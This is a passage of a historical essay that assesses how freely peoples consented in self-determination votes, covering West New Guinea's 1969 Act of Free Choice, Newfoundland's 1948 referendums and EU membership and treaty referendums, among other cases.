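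The UN left on May 1, 1963, as soon as the agreement allowed. Three days later, according to Musgrave's *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua*, the new administration banned every existing Papuan political party. UN experts were supposed to stay and help prepare the vote, but none did. UN Secretary-General U Thant explained in his *Report of the Secretary-General regarding the act of self-determination in West Irian* (1969) that Indonesia had not accepted his proposals and then stopped cooperating with the UN in 1965. Saltford cites a 1964 Australian memo reporting that U Thant did not intend to make much of the experts' absence.

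### Choosing the voters

At his government's request, the Dutch historian Pieter Drooglever wrote a long study of what followed. In his summary, in the Institute of Netherlands History's *Papers presented at the Seminar on the Act of Free Choice* (2008), he explains that Sukarno's successor, Suharto, held the vote because he urgently needed foreign credit and wanted to show that Indonesia kept its treaties. Suharto also made it clear that only one outcome would be acceptable.

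U Thant's envoy, the Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz Sanz, arrived in August 1968. The UN had planned to send up to 50 staff, but Indonesia objected, and he had only 16 for a territory about the size of California. He proposed direct voting in the towns and some form of collective consultation in the interior, but Indonesia refused. Saltford found evidence that senior Dutch and UN officials had agreed in 1963 to do without a direct vote, so the proposal may never have had a chance.

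Indonesia instead enlarged the territory's eight regional councils, whose members it had appointed. At first, approved organizations were to choose some of the new members, the existing councils were to choose tribal chiefs, and the people were to elect the rest, but in April 1969 Indonesia decided that official committees would propose the new members. Indonesia restaged some of the elections after the UN complained, and UN staff eventually saw the selection of 195 of the 1,022 people who took part. The Australian journalist Hugh Lunn watched one of these elections on the island of Biak, where a group of Indonesians walked into a silent crowd and picked out six men. Soldiers arrested three Papuans whose placards demanded a plebiscite. Ortiz Sanz, who was also there, said he had come only to observe.

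### Eight unanimous meetings

The authorities kept the assembly members under guard for several weeks before they met, and those chosen to speak had to rehearse. One member, the Reverend Origenes Hokujoku, later said an Indonesian general had warned them that dissent would not be tolerated, and had suggested that if they wanted their own country they could ask the Americans for a piece of the moon.

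The first assembly, with 175 members, met at Merauke on July 14, 1969. Indonesia's home minister told its members there was no alternative to staying with Indonesia, according to a passage of Ortiz Sanz's report that Ghana's delegate read out at the United Nations' *1812th plenary meeting* (1969). Twenty members then made almost identical speeches. The chairman asked the other 155 to stand if they agreed, and they all did. On July 19, when only three of the eight assemblies had met, Indonesia announced that the territory had already made its choice.

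All eight assemblies declared unanimously for Indonesia. A senior UN official, José Rolz-Bennett, had reportedly urged Indonesia in private to record a few No votes to make the result look more legitimate.

The territory had 700,000 to 800,000 people, and nobody knows how many wanted to join Indonesia. Members of the UN team privately said 95 percent supported independence. A British journalist who spoke to 300 to 400 Papuans in 1968 found none in favor of integration. These are impressions, and they probably reflect the views of people foreigners could reach. About half the population had lived outside the area the Dutch actually administered.

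The petitions sent to Ortiz Sanz are better evidence, at least of how the UN reported the matter. He told the General Assembly that more than half of the 179 he had received favored Indonesia. Saltford found records of 156 of them, of which 95 opposed Indonesia, 59 supported it and 2 were neutral. Even if the other 23 all supported Indonesia, the total in favor would be only 82 of 179. The lists are typed and easy to add up, so Saltford doubts that the discrepancy was a mistake.

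### Indonesia's defense

Indonesia called its method *musyawarah*, a traditional process of discussion until everyone agrees. It argued that Western voting was unsuitable for such an undeveloped society, that the terrain was too rugged for an ordinary poll, and that the agreement mentioned musyawarah but not a plebiscite. The regional councils, which Indonesia had appointed, had also approved the method. Indonesia held that the territory had been part of the nation since the proclamation of independence in 1945 and that the Act only confirmed this.

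The practical difficulties were real, but they did not prevent voting in the towns, where the Dutch had already held elections. Ortiz Sanz also thought that "one man, one vote" was impossible in some areas, and 30 years later he still described the method used as the most democratic one available. Ghana's delegate pointed out that Australia was using one man, one vote in the eastern half of the island, which had the same kind of terrain. He also asked whether Indonesia chose its own national leaders by musyawarah. Indonesia had elected a parliament by direct vote in 1955 and did so again in 1971.

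The legal argument is also weak. Musgrave notes that the agreement used the word musyawarah only for talks with the councils about procedure, and that its clause on who could take part covered every adult.

Indonesia's claim that Papuans were too undeveloped to vote also counts against Indonesia. If they could not understand a ballot paper, they could hardly understand what it meant to merge their country permanently with another. Resolution 1541, which Indonesia had voted for, calls for a people to have more political experience before choosing integration. Musgrave concludes that, by Indonesia's own account, the question was premature.

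The main problem was that members had reason to fear objecting, not that they decided by consensus. If a village talks until nobody objects, its decision may deserve more respect than a vote of 51 to 49, but only because any stubborn member could have held it up. At Nabire, where the third assembly met, a member asked Lunn whether he could guarantee that there would be no reprisals if 100 members spoke against Indonesia. Lunn said he could not.

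### An act of free choice

Ortiz Sanz told the UN that Indonesia had exercised tight political control throughout, and he expressed reservations about freedom of speech, movement and assembly. But he concluded that "an act of free choice" had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice", although the agreement had required international practice. Drooglever thinks the word "an" was also deliberate, because the vote had fallen too far short of the agreement for U Thant to call it "the" act. That is a lot to infer from one word, and U Thant's report elsewhere refers to "the result of the act of free choice".

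Several African governments objected when the General Assembly discussed the report in November 1969. Sierra Leone's delegate warned that South Africa, Portugal and Rhodesia could use similar arguments to deny black Africans a free vote. An amendment calling for another act of self-determination in 1975 failed by 60 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions. The Assembly then passed Resolution 2504 by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

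The resolution only took note of the reports, without affirming that the Papuans had consented. This made little practical difference, as the dispute came off the UN's agenda and the territory remained part of Indonesia. An armed independence movement is still fighting there.

### The Cameroons and Hawaii

The problem in the British Cameroons was that the ballot offered only two options, joining Nigeria or joining the neighboring Republic of Cameroon, a former French territory. Britain governed this strip of land along Nigeria's eastern border as a UN trust territory in two parts, and in February 1961 the UN supervised a vote in each. About 60 percent of voters in the north chose Nigeria, and about 70 percent in the south chose Cameroon.

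Britain and many UN members thought the territory was too small and poor to survive alone, and newly independent African states did not want more small countries. The main southern leaders had accepted the two-way ballot in 1959, although neither side had got what it first asked for. The objections were reasons to campaign against independence, but neither they nor the leaders' agreement justified keeping it off the ballot. Without that option, the southern result shows which neighbor voters preferred, but not whether they wanted to join either.

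Counting the two parts separately also changed the outcome. Together, they cast about 331,000 votes for Cameroon and 244,000 for Nigeria, so a single count would have sent the whole territory to Cameroon. Cameroon took its complaint about the north to the International Court of Justice, which declined in 1963 to rule on the merits because the trusteeship had already ended.

The south joined Cameroon as a state in a federation. In 1972 President Ahmadou Ahidjo abolished the federation by a national referendum. Officials reported almost no votes against, and the English-speaking minority could not have outvoted the rest of the country. Separatists in the English-speaking regions have been fighting the government since 2017, and thousands of people have died. The conflict doesn't prove that the south would have chosen independence in 1961, since much of the grievance concerns what Cameroon did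 later.

In Hawaii, by contrast, the missing option probably did not change the result. On June 27, 1959, about 94 percent of voters chose to become an American state rather than remain a territory. Neither independence nor free association was on the ballot. But the voters were American citizens, many of whom had moved from the mainland or were descended from immigrants, and there is little reason to think most of them wanted to leave the United States.

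The choice of voters mattered more for Native Hawaiians. American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian queen in 1893 while US marines were ashore. More than 21,000 people signed a petition against annexation in 1897, but the United States annexed the islands the next year without a vote. By the 1959 vote, Native Hawaiians were a small minority. Niihau, a private island where almost everyone was Native Hawaiian, was the only precinct to vote No.

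### The price of Guinea's No

In 1958 France gave its African territories a real power to refuse its new constitution. A Yes vote meant membership in a French-led Community, and a No meant immediate independence. Charles de Gaulle, the future president, told a crowd in Conakry, Guinea's capital, that France would not obstruct a No but that there would be consequences. On September 28 more than 95 percent of Guinea's voters said No, and the country became independent four days later.

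France cut off aid to Guinea and recalled most of its officials, teachers and doctors within weeks. Some of them took or destroyed files and equipment as they left. Ending the aid was harsh, but Guinea had no right to French money, and de Gaulle had given warning. Taking or destroying files and equipment was harder to justify, because it damaged the new state without saving France anything.

Every other territory voted Yes. Most were independent by the end of 1960 and kept French aid, so France seems to have punished Guinea for the way it left. The threat also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a Yes in a poor territory could mean that people liked the Community or that they feared losing their teachers.

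### Asking without a vote

Governments sometimes sent investigators instead of holding a vote. In 1962 Britain and Malaya wanted to bring the British colonies of North Borneo and Sarawak into a new federation, Malaysia. They appointed a commission under Lord Cobbold, a former governor of the Bank of England, to find out what the inhabitants thought. Each government chose two of the other four members, none of whom came from Borneo. Both governments had already publicly called the federation a desirable aim.

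The commission heard about 4,000 people over two months. It estimated that a third of the population strongly favored Malaysia, and that another third would accept it with safeguards. The rest wanted independence first or preferred British rule to continue. An inquiry can record this kind of conditional support, which a Yes-or-No ballot would hide. But nobody could check the estimate, and there was a majority only if the middle third was satisfied with the safeguards it got. Indonesia and the Philippines disputed the plan, so a UN mission investigated again in August 1963. It too found majority support, but Malaya had announced the date of the union before the mission finished.

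The inquiry in Bahrain was more convincing. Iran claimed the island, which was under British protection. In 1970 Iran and Britain agreed to let a UN envoy, Vittorio Winspeare Guicciardi, find out what Bahrainis wanted, and to accept his findings if the Security Council endorsed them. He spent about three weeks meeting clubs, societies, religious leaders and private citizens. He reported that an overwhelming majority wanted an independent state, and the Council unanimously endorsed his findings.

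He did not count votes either, but neither claimant controlled the inquiry, and the government that lost accepted the answer. His question was also narrow. Bahrainis said they did not want to belong to Iran, but nobody asked whether they wanted to be ruled by their emir, who dissolved their first elected parliament in 1975.

### The Cocos Islands and East Timor

| Case | Who decided | Options | UN role |
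|---|---|---|---|
| West New Guinea, 1969 | 1,022 people, mostly chosen by officials | Stay with Indonesia or leave | 16 staff, advising |
| British Cameroons, 1961 | Adult voters | Nigeria or Cameroon | Supervised the vote |
| Hawaii, 1959 | Resident American citizens | Statehood or territorial status | None |
| Guinea, 1958 | Adult voters | The French Community or independence | None |
| Cocos Islands, 1984 | 261 adult islanders | Independence, free association or integration | Observed the vote |
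| East Timor, 1999 | Adult voters, including exiles | Autonomy within Indonesia or independence | Ran the vote |

The Cocos (Keeling) Islands, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, gave voters the fullest choice of the six. The Clunies-Ross family had run the islands as a private estate since the 19th century, paying the Malay workers in tokens that only the family's store accepted. Australia bought most of the land in 1978. On April 6, 1984, with UN observers present, 229 islanders voted for integration with Australia, 21 for free association and 9 for independence.

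Australia was not neutral, since it preferred integration and promised to raise living standards. But the islanders could have refused by choosing either of two other options, and some did. This makes the vote unusually good evidence that a people can freely choose to join a larger state, although the islanders were very few and had little self-government to lose. Integration still did not bring full equality. The islanders vote in Australia's national elections, but most Western Australian laws have applied to them since 1992, and they cannot vote for the parliament that makes those laws.

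East Timor offers the closest comparison with West New Guinea, because Indonesia used the same method there before a direct vote was held. Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony in 1975, and the next year an assembly of a few dozen selected members in Dili unanimously asked for integration. The UN did not accept this. In 1999, after Suharto's fall, Indonesia agreed to let the UN hold a direct and secret vote on autonomy within Indonesia. On August 30, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy and so chose independence. Two decades of brutal occupation had probably hardened opinion against Indonesia, so we cannot infer from the 1999 result exactly what the Timorese wanted in 1976. But the result is a good reason to disregard a unanimous vote by an assembly that an occupier has picked.

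On paper, East Timor's choice was much the same as West New Guinea's, to stay with Indonesia or leave. The votes differed in who took part and who observed them. By Saltford's count, the UN sent more than 1,000 people to East Timor, including several hundred police.

But the agreement left security to Indonesia rather than the UN. Militias backed by the Indonesian army attacked independence supporters before the vote, and almost 99 percent of registered voters turned out anyway. After the UN announced the result on September 4, the militias and soldiers killed more than 1,000 people, drove much of the population from their homes and burned most of the towns. The Timorese had been able to vote No, but enforcing the result took an Australian-led force, which landed on September 20.

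## Newfoundland: from elected government to appointed commission to Canadian province

In 1933 Newfoundland's elected legislature voted to stop holding elections and let administrators appointed in London run the country. Very few self-governing peoples have had their own representatives give up self-government, as Newfoundland's did, without a military threat and without joining a larger democracy. Fifteen years later Newfoundlanders gave a quite different kind of consent when they narrowly voted to become a province of Canada.

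### Close to default

Newfoundland gained responsible government, meaning a cabinet answerable to an elected assembly, in 1855. By the 1920s it was a dominion with the same formal status as Canada, but it had fewer than 300,000 people and depended heavily on fish. It had borrowed to fight the First World War and then borrowed again to pay the interest. Overton (1990) reports in *Economic Crisis and the End of Democracy* that interest took 40 percent of revenue in 1927–28, before the Depression began.

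In April 1932 a riot at the legislature helped bring down the government of Sir Richard Squires. Frederick Alderdice's party won 24 of the 27 seats that June. He had promised during the campaign to look into government by an appointed commission, and to consult the voters before introducing it.

When Alderdice moved toward a partial default late that year, Britain and Canada helped him make the next payment. A royal commission then began hearing witnesses in private. Its chairman was Lord Amulree, a Scottish Labour peer, and its other two members were Canadians. The Newfoundland Royal Commission's *Amulree Report* (1933) blamed the crisis largely on a generation of "greed, graft and corruption". It argued that politicians had taught people to expect everything from the government, so that a man who lost his cow looked to his assembly member for another. It recommended giving the country a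 rest from politics.

Two pages on the history site Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage dispute this diagnosis. *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934* argues that Newfoundland's politicians were no more corrupt than those elsewhere, and *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government* adds that the report ignored the effects of the Depression. The second criticism goes too far, since the report described half-closed mines, emigrants coming home without work, and the loss of about $1 million a year that emigrants had sent to relatives. But suspending elections would not raise the world price of fish, which had fallen for reasons other than political corruption.

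The report also considered keeping elections and making strict Treasury control of spending permanent. It conceded that the existing controls worked "admirably" at preventing waste, but objected that they could not produce a plan for recovery and that a later legislature might repeal them, which is true of any good policy in a democracy.

### The promise to ask first

When Amulree arrived, Alderdice's cabinet favored partial default and opposed government by commission. According to Overton, London decided in mid-1933 to make further aid conditional on a "strict form of control", and the British Treasury insisted that there be no default. Amulree's job was to get the Newfoundland government to agree without an election, because a campaign would cause speculation in its bonds.

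Heritage's *The Newfoundland Royal Commission, 1933* describes the case for Britain, which is that a lender can reasonably refuse to guarantee the debts of a government that remains free to borrow more. That reasoning justifies control over borrowing, but it is a poor argument for also appointing the ministers of education and justice.

The report came out on November 21, 1933, with a large interest payment due on January 1. Alderdice called Britain's terms "particularly generous" and said the country's interests had to come before its status, according to the press account *Newfoundland Report*. The House of Assembly approved the plan about a week later, and the upper house followed. The opposition Liberals had only two seats and objected half-heartedly.

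Voters had given Alderdice's majority permission to investigate a commission, but he had promised them the final decision. The legislature therefore had a weaker mandate than East Germany's in 1990, even though Alderdice had won by a much bigger margin than any East German party. The January deadline partly excuses not holding a vote. But Britain and Canada had helped with an earlier payment, and another short loan would have allowed time for a vote, since Newfoundland had organized its 1932 election in about two months.

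Voters might well have approved government by commission. Overton argues that earlier historians underestimated local support for suspending democracy among newspapers, the Board of Trade and some labor leaders. William Coaker, founder of the fishermen's union, had called for a commission as early as 1925. He wanted a party to fight an election on that single issue, after which nine men would govern for ten years. In 1933 his main complaint was that Alderdice had broken his pledge. The commission Newfoundland got had no fixed term, and Newfoundlanders had not chosen its members.

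Walter Monroe, a former prime minister, told Amulree he had heard that people were sick of politics and would like ten years of commission government, but he doubted it and suggested testing opinion at a general election. Gene Long thinks Monroe was being disingenuous, because most of the merchant elite already favored the idea. The advice was still good, because the lack of much public protest is weaker evidence of public opinion than an election would have been, given that opponents had about a week to organize.

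### A promise without a date

The Commission of Government took office on February 16, 1934. It consisted of the governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland. Each member had one vote under the Amulree plan, so the governor and the British commissioners could outvote the Newfoundlanders. The British government appointed all of them and could overrule their laws. Alderdice became one of the commissioners.

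The Commission reorganized the civil service, built small hospitals along the coast and set up a rural police force. It did much less about poverty, and thousands of families still lived on relief worth about six cents a day per person. It needed an annual British grant to balance the budget. According to *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949* (Neary, 1983), a *Daily Express* reporter found the Commission "overwhelmingly unpopular" in 1939. Thomas Lodge, one of the first British commissioners, published *Dictatorship in Newfoundland* the same year.

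The arrangement was meant to be temporary. The report promised that Britain would restore responsible government "on request from the people of Newfoundland" once Newfoundland was self-supporting again. In principle, this partly answers Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery, because the people would get their freedom back. But as Neary points out, nobody defined "self-supporting" or set a procedure for restoring self-government. The plan also closed the legislature, which was the obvious body to make the request.

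The Second World War soon tested the promise. Canada and the United States built bases in Newfoundland, and in the summer of 1942 about 20,000 Newfoundlanders worked on defense construction. In 1941 the country began making interest-free loans to Britain, its guardian, which strongly suggests that it was self-supporting.

British officials expected the boom to end with the war, and feared that a restored government would borrow freely and then need rescuing again. They also wanted to avoid disrupting the war effort and to let Newfoundlanders serving overseas take part in any decision. There was also little local pressure for change. Clement Attlee, then the minister responsible, visited in 1942 and compared the typical Newfoundlander to a man who has sworn off drink, is tired of abstaining, and does not quite trust himself to drink moderately.

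Some of these were good reasons to wait, especially the one about soldiers, but none of them had been part of the 1933 promise. Waiting also meant that no elected Newfoundlander had any say when Britain promised the United States sites for bases in Newfoundland for 99 years in September 1940. Britain announced in December 1943 that it would consult the people once the war in Europe was over.

### How Confederation reached the ballot

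In 1944 the British minister Lord Cranborne supported a plan to finance about ten years of reconstruction. The Commission later estimated the cost at $100 million. Newfoundland would regain self-government but would need British permission to borrow abroad while the plan lasted. The commissioners told Cranborne that announcing the plan before a vote would guarantee "an overwhelming vote in favour of a return to responsible government". The Treasury refused to pay. Most of the spending would have been in Canadian dollars, and Britain was already borrowing heavily from Canada.

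So the option that officials expected to win easily was gone before anyone voted. Britain had a real reason, since it could not be obliged to offer money it did not have. It then looked for someone else to support Newfoundland, and in September 1945 Alexander Clutterbuck, an official who had been secretary to the Amulree commission, went to Ottawa. Canada would not finance a separate Newfoundland but would welcome it into Confederation, the Canadian union. Neary found that the two governments agreed to work toward this and thought any hint of their cooperation would be disastrous.

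Newfoundlanders elected a National Convention in June 1946, on a low turnout, to recommend choices for a referendum. One delegation went to London, where officials politely told it to expect little more help. Another went to Ottawa and came back with possible terms for joining Canada. Its members included Joseph Smallwood, a journalist and former union organizer who became the leading advocate of Confederation. In January 1948 he moved to put Confederation on the ballot, but the Convention rejected his motion by 29 votes to 16 and recommended only responsible government and the existing Commission as choices.

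Smallwood denounced the majority as "twenty-nine dictators" and organized a petition that drew about 50,000 signatures. On March 11, Britain announced that Confederation would be on the ballot after all. Neary and FitzGerald (1992), in *The Confederation of Newfoundland with Canada, 1946-1949*, disagree about much, but both conclude that Britain did not need the petition to persuade it.

Opponents were furious that Britain had put Confederation on the ballot against the wishes of the Convention, the only body Newfoundlanders had elected since 1932. However, the Convention had only the power to advise, and 41 percent of voters went on to choose Confederation. Leaving it out would have been the same mistake as leaving independence off the ballot in the British Cameroons.

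The order of events is harder to defend. The Responsible Government League wanted to restore self-government first, so that an elected cabinet could negotiate with Canada as an equal and refuse to join if it disliked the offer. Instead, Newfoundlanders voted on Canada's proposed terms, and then an unelected delegation dominated by Confederates negotiated the final terms and signed them in December 1948.

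### Two votes and several possible winners

Britain ruled that if no option won a majority, the top two would go to a second vote. FitzGerald puts turnout at 88 percent in the first vote and 85 percent in the second. The regional figures come from Heritage's *The 1948 Referendums*. The Avalon Peninsula, in the southeast, includes the capital, St. John's.

| Vote | Responsible government | Confederation | Commission |
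|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, total | 69,400 (44.6%) | 64,066 (41.1%) | 22,311 (14.3%) |
| June 3, Avalon | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| June 3, other districts | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| July 22, total | 71,334 (47.7%) | 78,323 (52.3%) | Not on the ballot |
| July 22, Avalon | 66% | 34% | Not on the ballot |
| July 22, other districts | 30% | 70% | Not on the ballot |

Between the two votes, Confederation gained 14,257 votes and responsible government gained 1,934, while the total vote fell by 6,120. The simplest explanation is that nearly two thirds of the Commission's supporters moved to Confederation and most of the rest stayed home. But these are net changes, so some people may have switched between the two leading options, and some June voters may have stayed home while others voted for the first time.

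Other rules would have given other results, if people had cast the same votes:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most votes on June 3 wins | Responsible government, by 5,334 |
| Runoff between the top two (the actual rule) | Confederation, by 6,989 |
| Runoff with a 55 percent threshold, as in Montenegro | Confederation falls 3,989 votes short |
| Runoff with a two-thirds threshold | Confederation falls 21,449 votes short |
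| The Convention's ballot, without Confederation | Probably responsible government |

A two-thirds rule is not a neutral safeguard, because someone has to choose the default for when no option reaches the threshold. If the default had been the status quo, Newfoundland would have kept the Commission, which 86 percent of voters had just rejected. If it had been responsible government, on the grounds that Britain had promised to restore it, the 48 percent who voted for it would have prevailed over the 52 percent who voted for confederation. Raising the threshold therefore makes the choice of default more important.

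To win on the Convention's ballot, responsible government would have needed the votes of only about 13 percent of the people who chose Confederation in June. It would very likely have got them, although some of these voters might have preferred five more years of the Commission in the hope of joining Canada later.

Voters were never asked to choose between only Confederation and the Commission. To win that vote, Confederation would have needed about a fifth of those who had voted for responsible government. Many of them might have preferred the Commission, because it at least kept independence possible. If more than four fifths did, Confederation would have lost to the Commission, and the Commission would probably have lost to responsible government, which lost to Confederation in July. With preferences like these, whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the winner. We can't tell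 whether Newfoundlanders had such preferences, because the ballots recorded only first choices. The July vote is not a clean measure of people's second choices in June either, because seven weeks of hard campaigning came between the two votes.

This complicates the argument over the promise of 1933. Britain could say that it had offered to restore responsible government on request and that most voters had not requested it. But a majority probably would have requested it on the Convention's ballot, so whether "the people" asked for their old government back depended on which other options the ballot offered.

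### Religion, region and money

The second campaign was ugly. The Catholic archbishop, E.P. Roche, opposed Confederation, and his archdiocese's newspaper had campaigned against it. The Confederates used this to win over Protestants. Under Confederate pressure, the leaders of the Loyal Orange Association, a Protestant fraternal order, wrote to members condemning the Church's efforts at "sectional domination". The Confederates also called their opponents disloyal and promoted "British Union". Opponents put up posters in St. John's that read "Confederation Means British Union With French Canada". Both camps spread misinformation, according to Active History's *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (2018).

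Heritage's *Referendum Voting Trends by District* shows how sharp the division was. Ferryland, which was 98 percent Catholic, voted 85 percent for responsible government. Burgeo–La Poile was 99 percent Protestant and voted 89 percent for Confederation. But five of the 25 districts went against their religious majority, and all five voted with their region. Mostly Protestant Harbour Grace, on the Avalon, chose responsible government, while mostly Catholic St. George's–Port au Port, on the west coast, chose Confederation. Religion and region overlap too much for district totals to separate their effects, and the totals cannot show how individual Catholics or Protestants voted.

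Money probably mattered at least as much. Hiller (2023), in *Canada, War and Independent Newfoundland, 1914–1949*, thinks Canada's welfare state gave the Confederates an overall advantage. Canada paid mothers a monthly cash allowance for each child, and the Amulree Report had noted that some fishing families had until recently never seen money. Confederate newspapers told parents that a good parent would vote for union. Some opponents regarded the allowance as bribery, but unlike the secret payments to Scottish politicians in 1706, it was offered publicly, and Canada would owe it to families as citizens.

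### Was there a plot?

Claims that Britain and Canada had stolen the vote began within days of the result. The best-known recent version is *Don't Tell the Newfoundlanders* (2012) by Greg Malone, a Newfoundland comedian and activist. He starts from the 1933 promise that elected government would be suspended only until the country could pay its own way, as The Independent's *An "unruly and prodigal child" (Part 2)* summarizes it. In his view, most Newfoundlanders wanted their country back first, and might or might not have joined Canada afterwards. The Maclean's review, *Don't Tell the Newfoundlanders*, quotes him describing what happened instead as "connivance, duplicity, mendacity and abuse".

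The historian Jeff Webb (2013), in *Confederation as Conspiracy*, accepts most of Malone's facts, including that both governments wanted union and did what they could behind the scenes to encourage it. He objects that historians had already published nearly all of this and that Malone's conclusions are polemical. Neary had reached a similar verdict thirty years earlier, writing that "to influence is not to engineer".

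Little evidence supports the strongest version of the claim, that someone falsified the count. Neary wrote in 1983 that nobody had produced any evidence of electoral irregularities. FitzGerald, who is much more critical of the Confederates, says there were some in the second campaign. A switch of 3,495 votes would have reversed the result, so even fairly small frauds could have mattered if they had all favored one side. But British rigging seems less likely because Britain had detailed plans for restoring responsible government if that option won, and it let Confederation lose the first round.

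The weaker version is largely true. In 1943 British ministers told Parliament that they did not want to impose any particular solution, but by the time people voted, Britain had secretly agreed on one with Canada. FitzGerald adds that the Confederates received Canadian money, and that in the second campaign they worked with the governor and members of the Commission, which was running the referendum. When Britain told Newfoundlanders to expect no more aid, they deserved to know that it also wanted them to join Canada. The refusal of aid was sincere, as the Treasury's resistance in 1944 shows, but voters had no way to judge that. The margin was so small that we can't rule out that openness would have changed the result.

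Still, Newfoundlanders could have refused, and nearly half of the voters chose against Confederation. Heritage's *Why did Confederation Win?* argues that the anti-Confederates would probably have won with a campaign as professional as Smallwood's. They had split into two parties, one of which, Chesley Crosbie's Economic Union Party, wanted a special trading relationship with the United States. That option was not on the ballot, so the party's supporters had to vote for responsible government. If better campaigning could have beaten Confederation, the two governments had not settled the outcome in advance.

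### After the vote

Newfoundland became Canada's tenth province on March 31, 1949, with no agreed way to leave. It gave up any claim to be a sovereign state again, but regained much of the self-government it had lost in 1934. Newfoundlanders could again elect a legislature, and they elected seven members of Canada's House of Commons. Neary argues that provincial premiers had more freedom to spend than Cranborne's plan would have given the leaders of an independent Newfoundland.

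Smallwood's Liberals won the first provincial election that May with 65.5 percent of the vote, according to the Canadian Elections Database's *May 27 1949 (NL)*, and took 63.6 percent in 1951. Because the Liberals had led the campaign for Confederation, their victories suggest that many people who had voted against it soon accepted it, or at least saw no point in opposing it further. The essay *Reluctant Union*, from Canada's History, attributes this acceptance partly to Newfoundland's earlier poverty. But neither election was a vote on the union, and a new government handing out new benefits has an advantage with voters.

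Some people dispute how Newfoundland joined Canada. The historian Moore (2025) considers Malone's book a lurid conspiracy theory and was dismayed to find that it had become a television documentary.

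## European Union treaties: accession votes, repeat votes and the Lisbon Treaty

Newfoundlanders nearly refused Confederation, and we can't know how long a refusal would have lasted. In Europe, voters have rejected European Union membership or treaties several times in free votes with honest counts, and their governments responded in different ways. Norway's governments accepted two refusals, the Danish and Irish governments held second votes, and the French and Dutch governments had their parliaments approve most of a treaty that voters had rejected.

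### What the member states transfer

The EU may use only the powers listed in its treaties, a rule lawyers call conferral. Most laws need the agreement of both the Council, where each government has a vote, and the directly elected European Parliament. Under the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, a law normally passes the Council if it has the support of at least 55 percent of the member states and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's people.

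A government can therefore be outvoted on something it cares about, such as farm subsidies, but it always keeps its vote. Small countries also get more seats in the Parliament than their share of the population warrants. Under Lisbon each country has between 6 and 96 seats, so a Maltese member represented about 70,000 people at the time and a German member about 850,000. In 1707, by contrast, Scotland got fewer seats in the House of Commons than its share of the population warranted.

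Adding to the EU's powers takes a new treaty, which every member has to ratify. A member that refuses a new treaty therefore stops it for everyone, while a country that refuses to join the EU stops only its own accession. This difference explains much of how governments responded to each kind of No vote.

### Joining and declining to join

In 2003, nine countries held referendums on joining the EU. A tenth, Cyprus, canceled its referendum when talks on reuniting the island broke down, and its parliament ratified accession instead, according to European Sources Online's *Enlargement of the European Union* (2003). The results below come from the Congressional Research Service's *European Union Candidate Countries* (2003). The last column is the product of the first two and is approximate because it ignores spoiled ballots.

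| Country | Yes | Turnout | Yes voters as a share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 53.6% | 91.0% | 49% |
| Slovenia | 89.2% | 60.3% | 54% |
| Hungary | 83.8% | 45.6% | 38% |
| Lithuania | 91.1% | 63.4% | 58% |
| Slovakia | 92.5% | 52.2% | 48% |
| Poland | 77.5% | 58.9% | 46% |
| Czech Republic | 77.3% | 55.2% | 43% |
| Estonia | 66.8% | 66.0% | 44% |
| Latvia | 66.9% | 72.5% | 49% |

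Malta had the narrowest result, but a larger share of its electorate voted Yes than in Hungary, where Yes won by five to one. Malta's Labour Party, which opposed joining, claimed victory by counting everyone who had not voted Yes as opposed. By that standard, accession would have failed in seven of the nine countries. The claim is weak because people stay home for many reasons. The pro-membership Nationalists settled the matter by winning a general election five weeks later, as Cronin (2003) reports in *Hungary 'Yes' vote sparks celebration despite low turnout*.

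Still, some people stayed home as a way of opposing accession. The Congressional Research Service notes that opponents in several countries encouraged abstention rather than a No vote, which probably inflated the Yes percentages. Abstaining could also defeat a referendum where the law required a minimum turnout. Slovakia's referendum counted only if half the electorate took part. No voters cast 6.2 percent of the vote and provided about three points of the 52.2 percent turnout. If they had all stayed home, turnout would have been about 49 percent and the referendum would have failed. Hungary had replaced its 50 percent rule in 1997, and under the old rule its accession vote would not have counted.

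Governments also chose when to hold the votes. Estonia and Latvia had the most doubtful publics, and their governments scheduled their referendums last in the hope that earlier Yes votes elsewhere would sway voters, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The hungarians approved their country's membership to the European Union* (2003). Choosing a favorable date is a mild form of influence, and voters can resist it. In 1994 Finland and Sweden voted to join a few weeks before Norway's referendum, but 52 percent of Norwegians voted No.

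Norwegians had also rejected membership in 1972, by 53.5 percent. Both times their government had signed an accession treaty and campaigned for Yes, but it gave up on membership after the vote, and the other applicants joined without Norway. These are clear cases of a people using its power to refuse, although the existing members lost very little by respecting the refusal.

Norway refused to join the EU but still adopts European law. Since 1994 it has belonged to the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the EU's single market in return for adopting most of the market's rules. Norway has no vote on those rules. Its parliament can reject a rule, so the country remains sovereign, but Norwegians arguably have less say over the market's rules than Danes do.

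Iceland has the same arrangement, and opponents of EU membership there cite it as a reason not to join. In August 2026 Icelanders voted by 52.8 to 47.2 percent against reopening membership talks, according to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026). The result will probably end the discussion until at least 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026).

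### Asking the Danes and the Irish again

Three times, voters in a small member state rejected a new EU treaty and then approved it within about 16 months. The vote figures are from *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan 2015), which draws on surveys and interviews with 38 campaigners.

| Vote | Yes | Turnout | No voters as a share of the electorate | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
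| Denmark on Maastricht, June 1992 | 49.3% | 83.1% | 42% | |
| Denmark on Maastricht, May 1993 | 56.7% | 86.5% | 37% | Four opt-outs |
| Ireland on Nice, June 2001 | 46.1% | 34.8% | 19% | |
| Ireland on Nice, October 2002 | 62.9% | 49.5% | 18% | A declaration on neutrality |
| Ireland on Lisbon, June 2008 | 46.6% | 53.1% | 28% | |
| Ireland on Lisbon, October 2009 | 67.1% | 59% | 19% | Guarantees, and a commissioner for every country |

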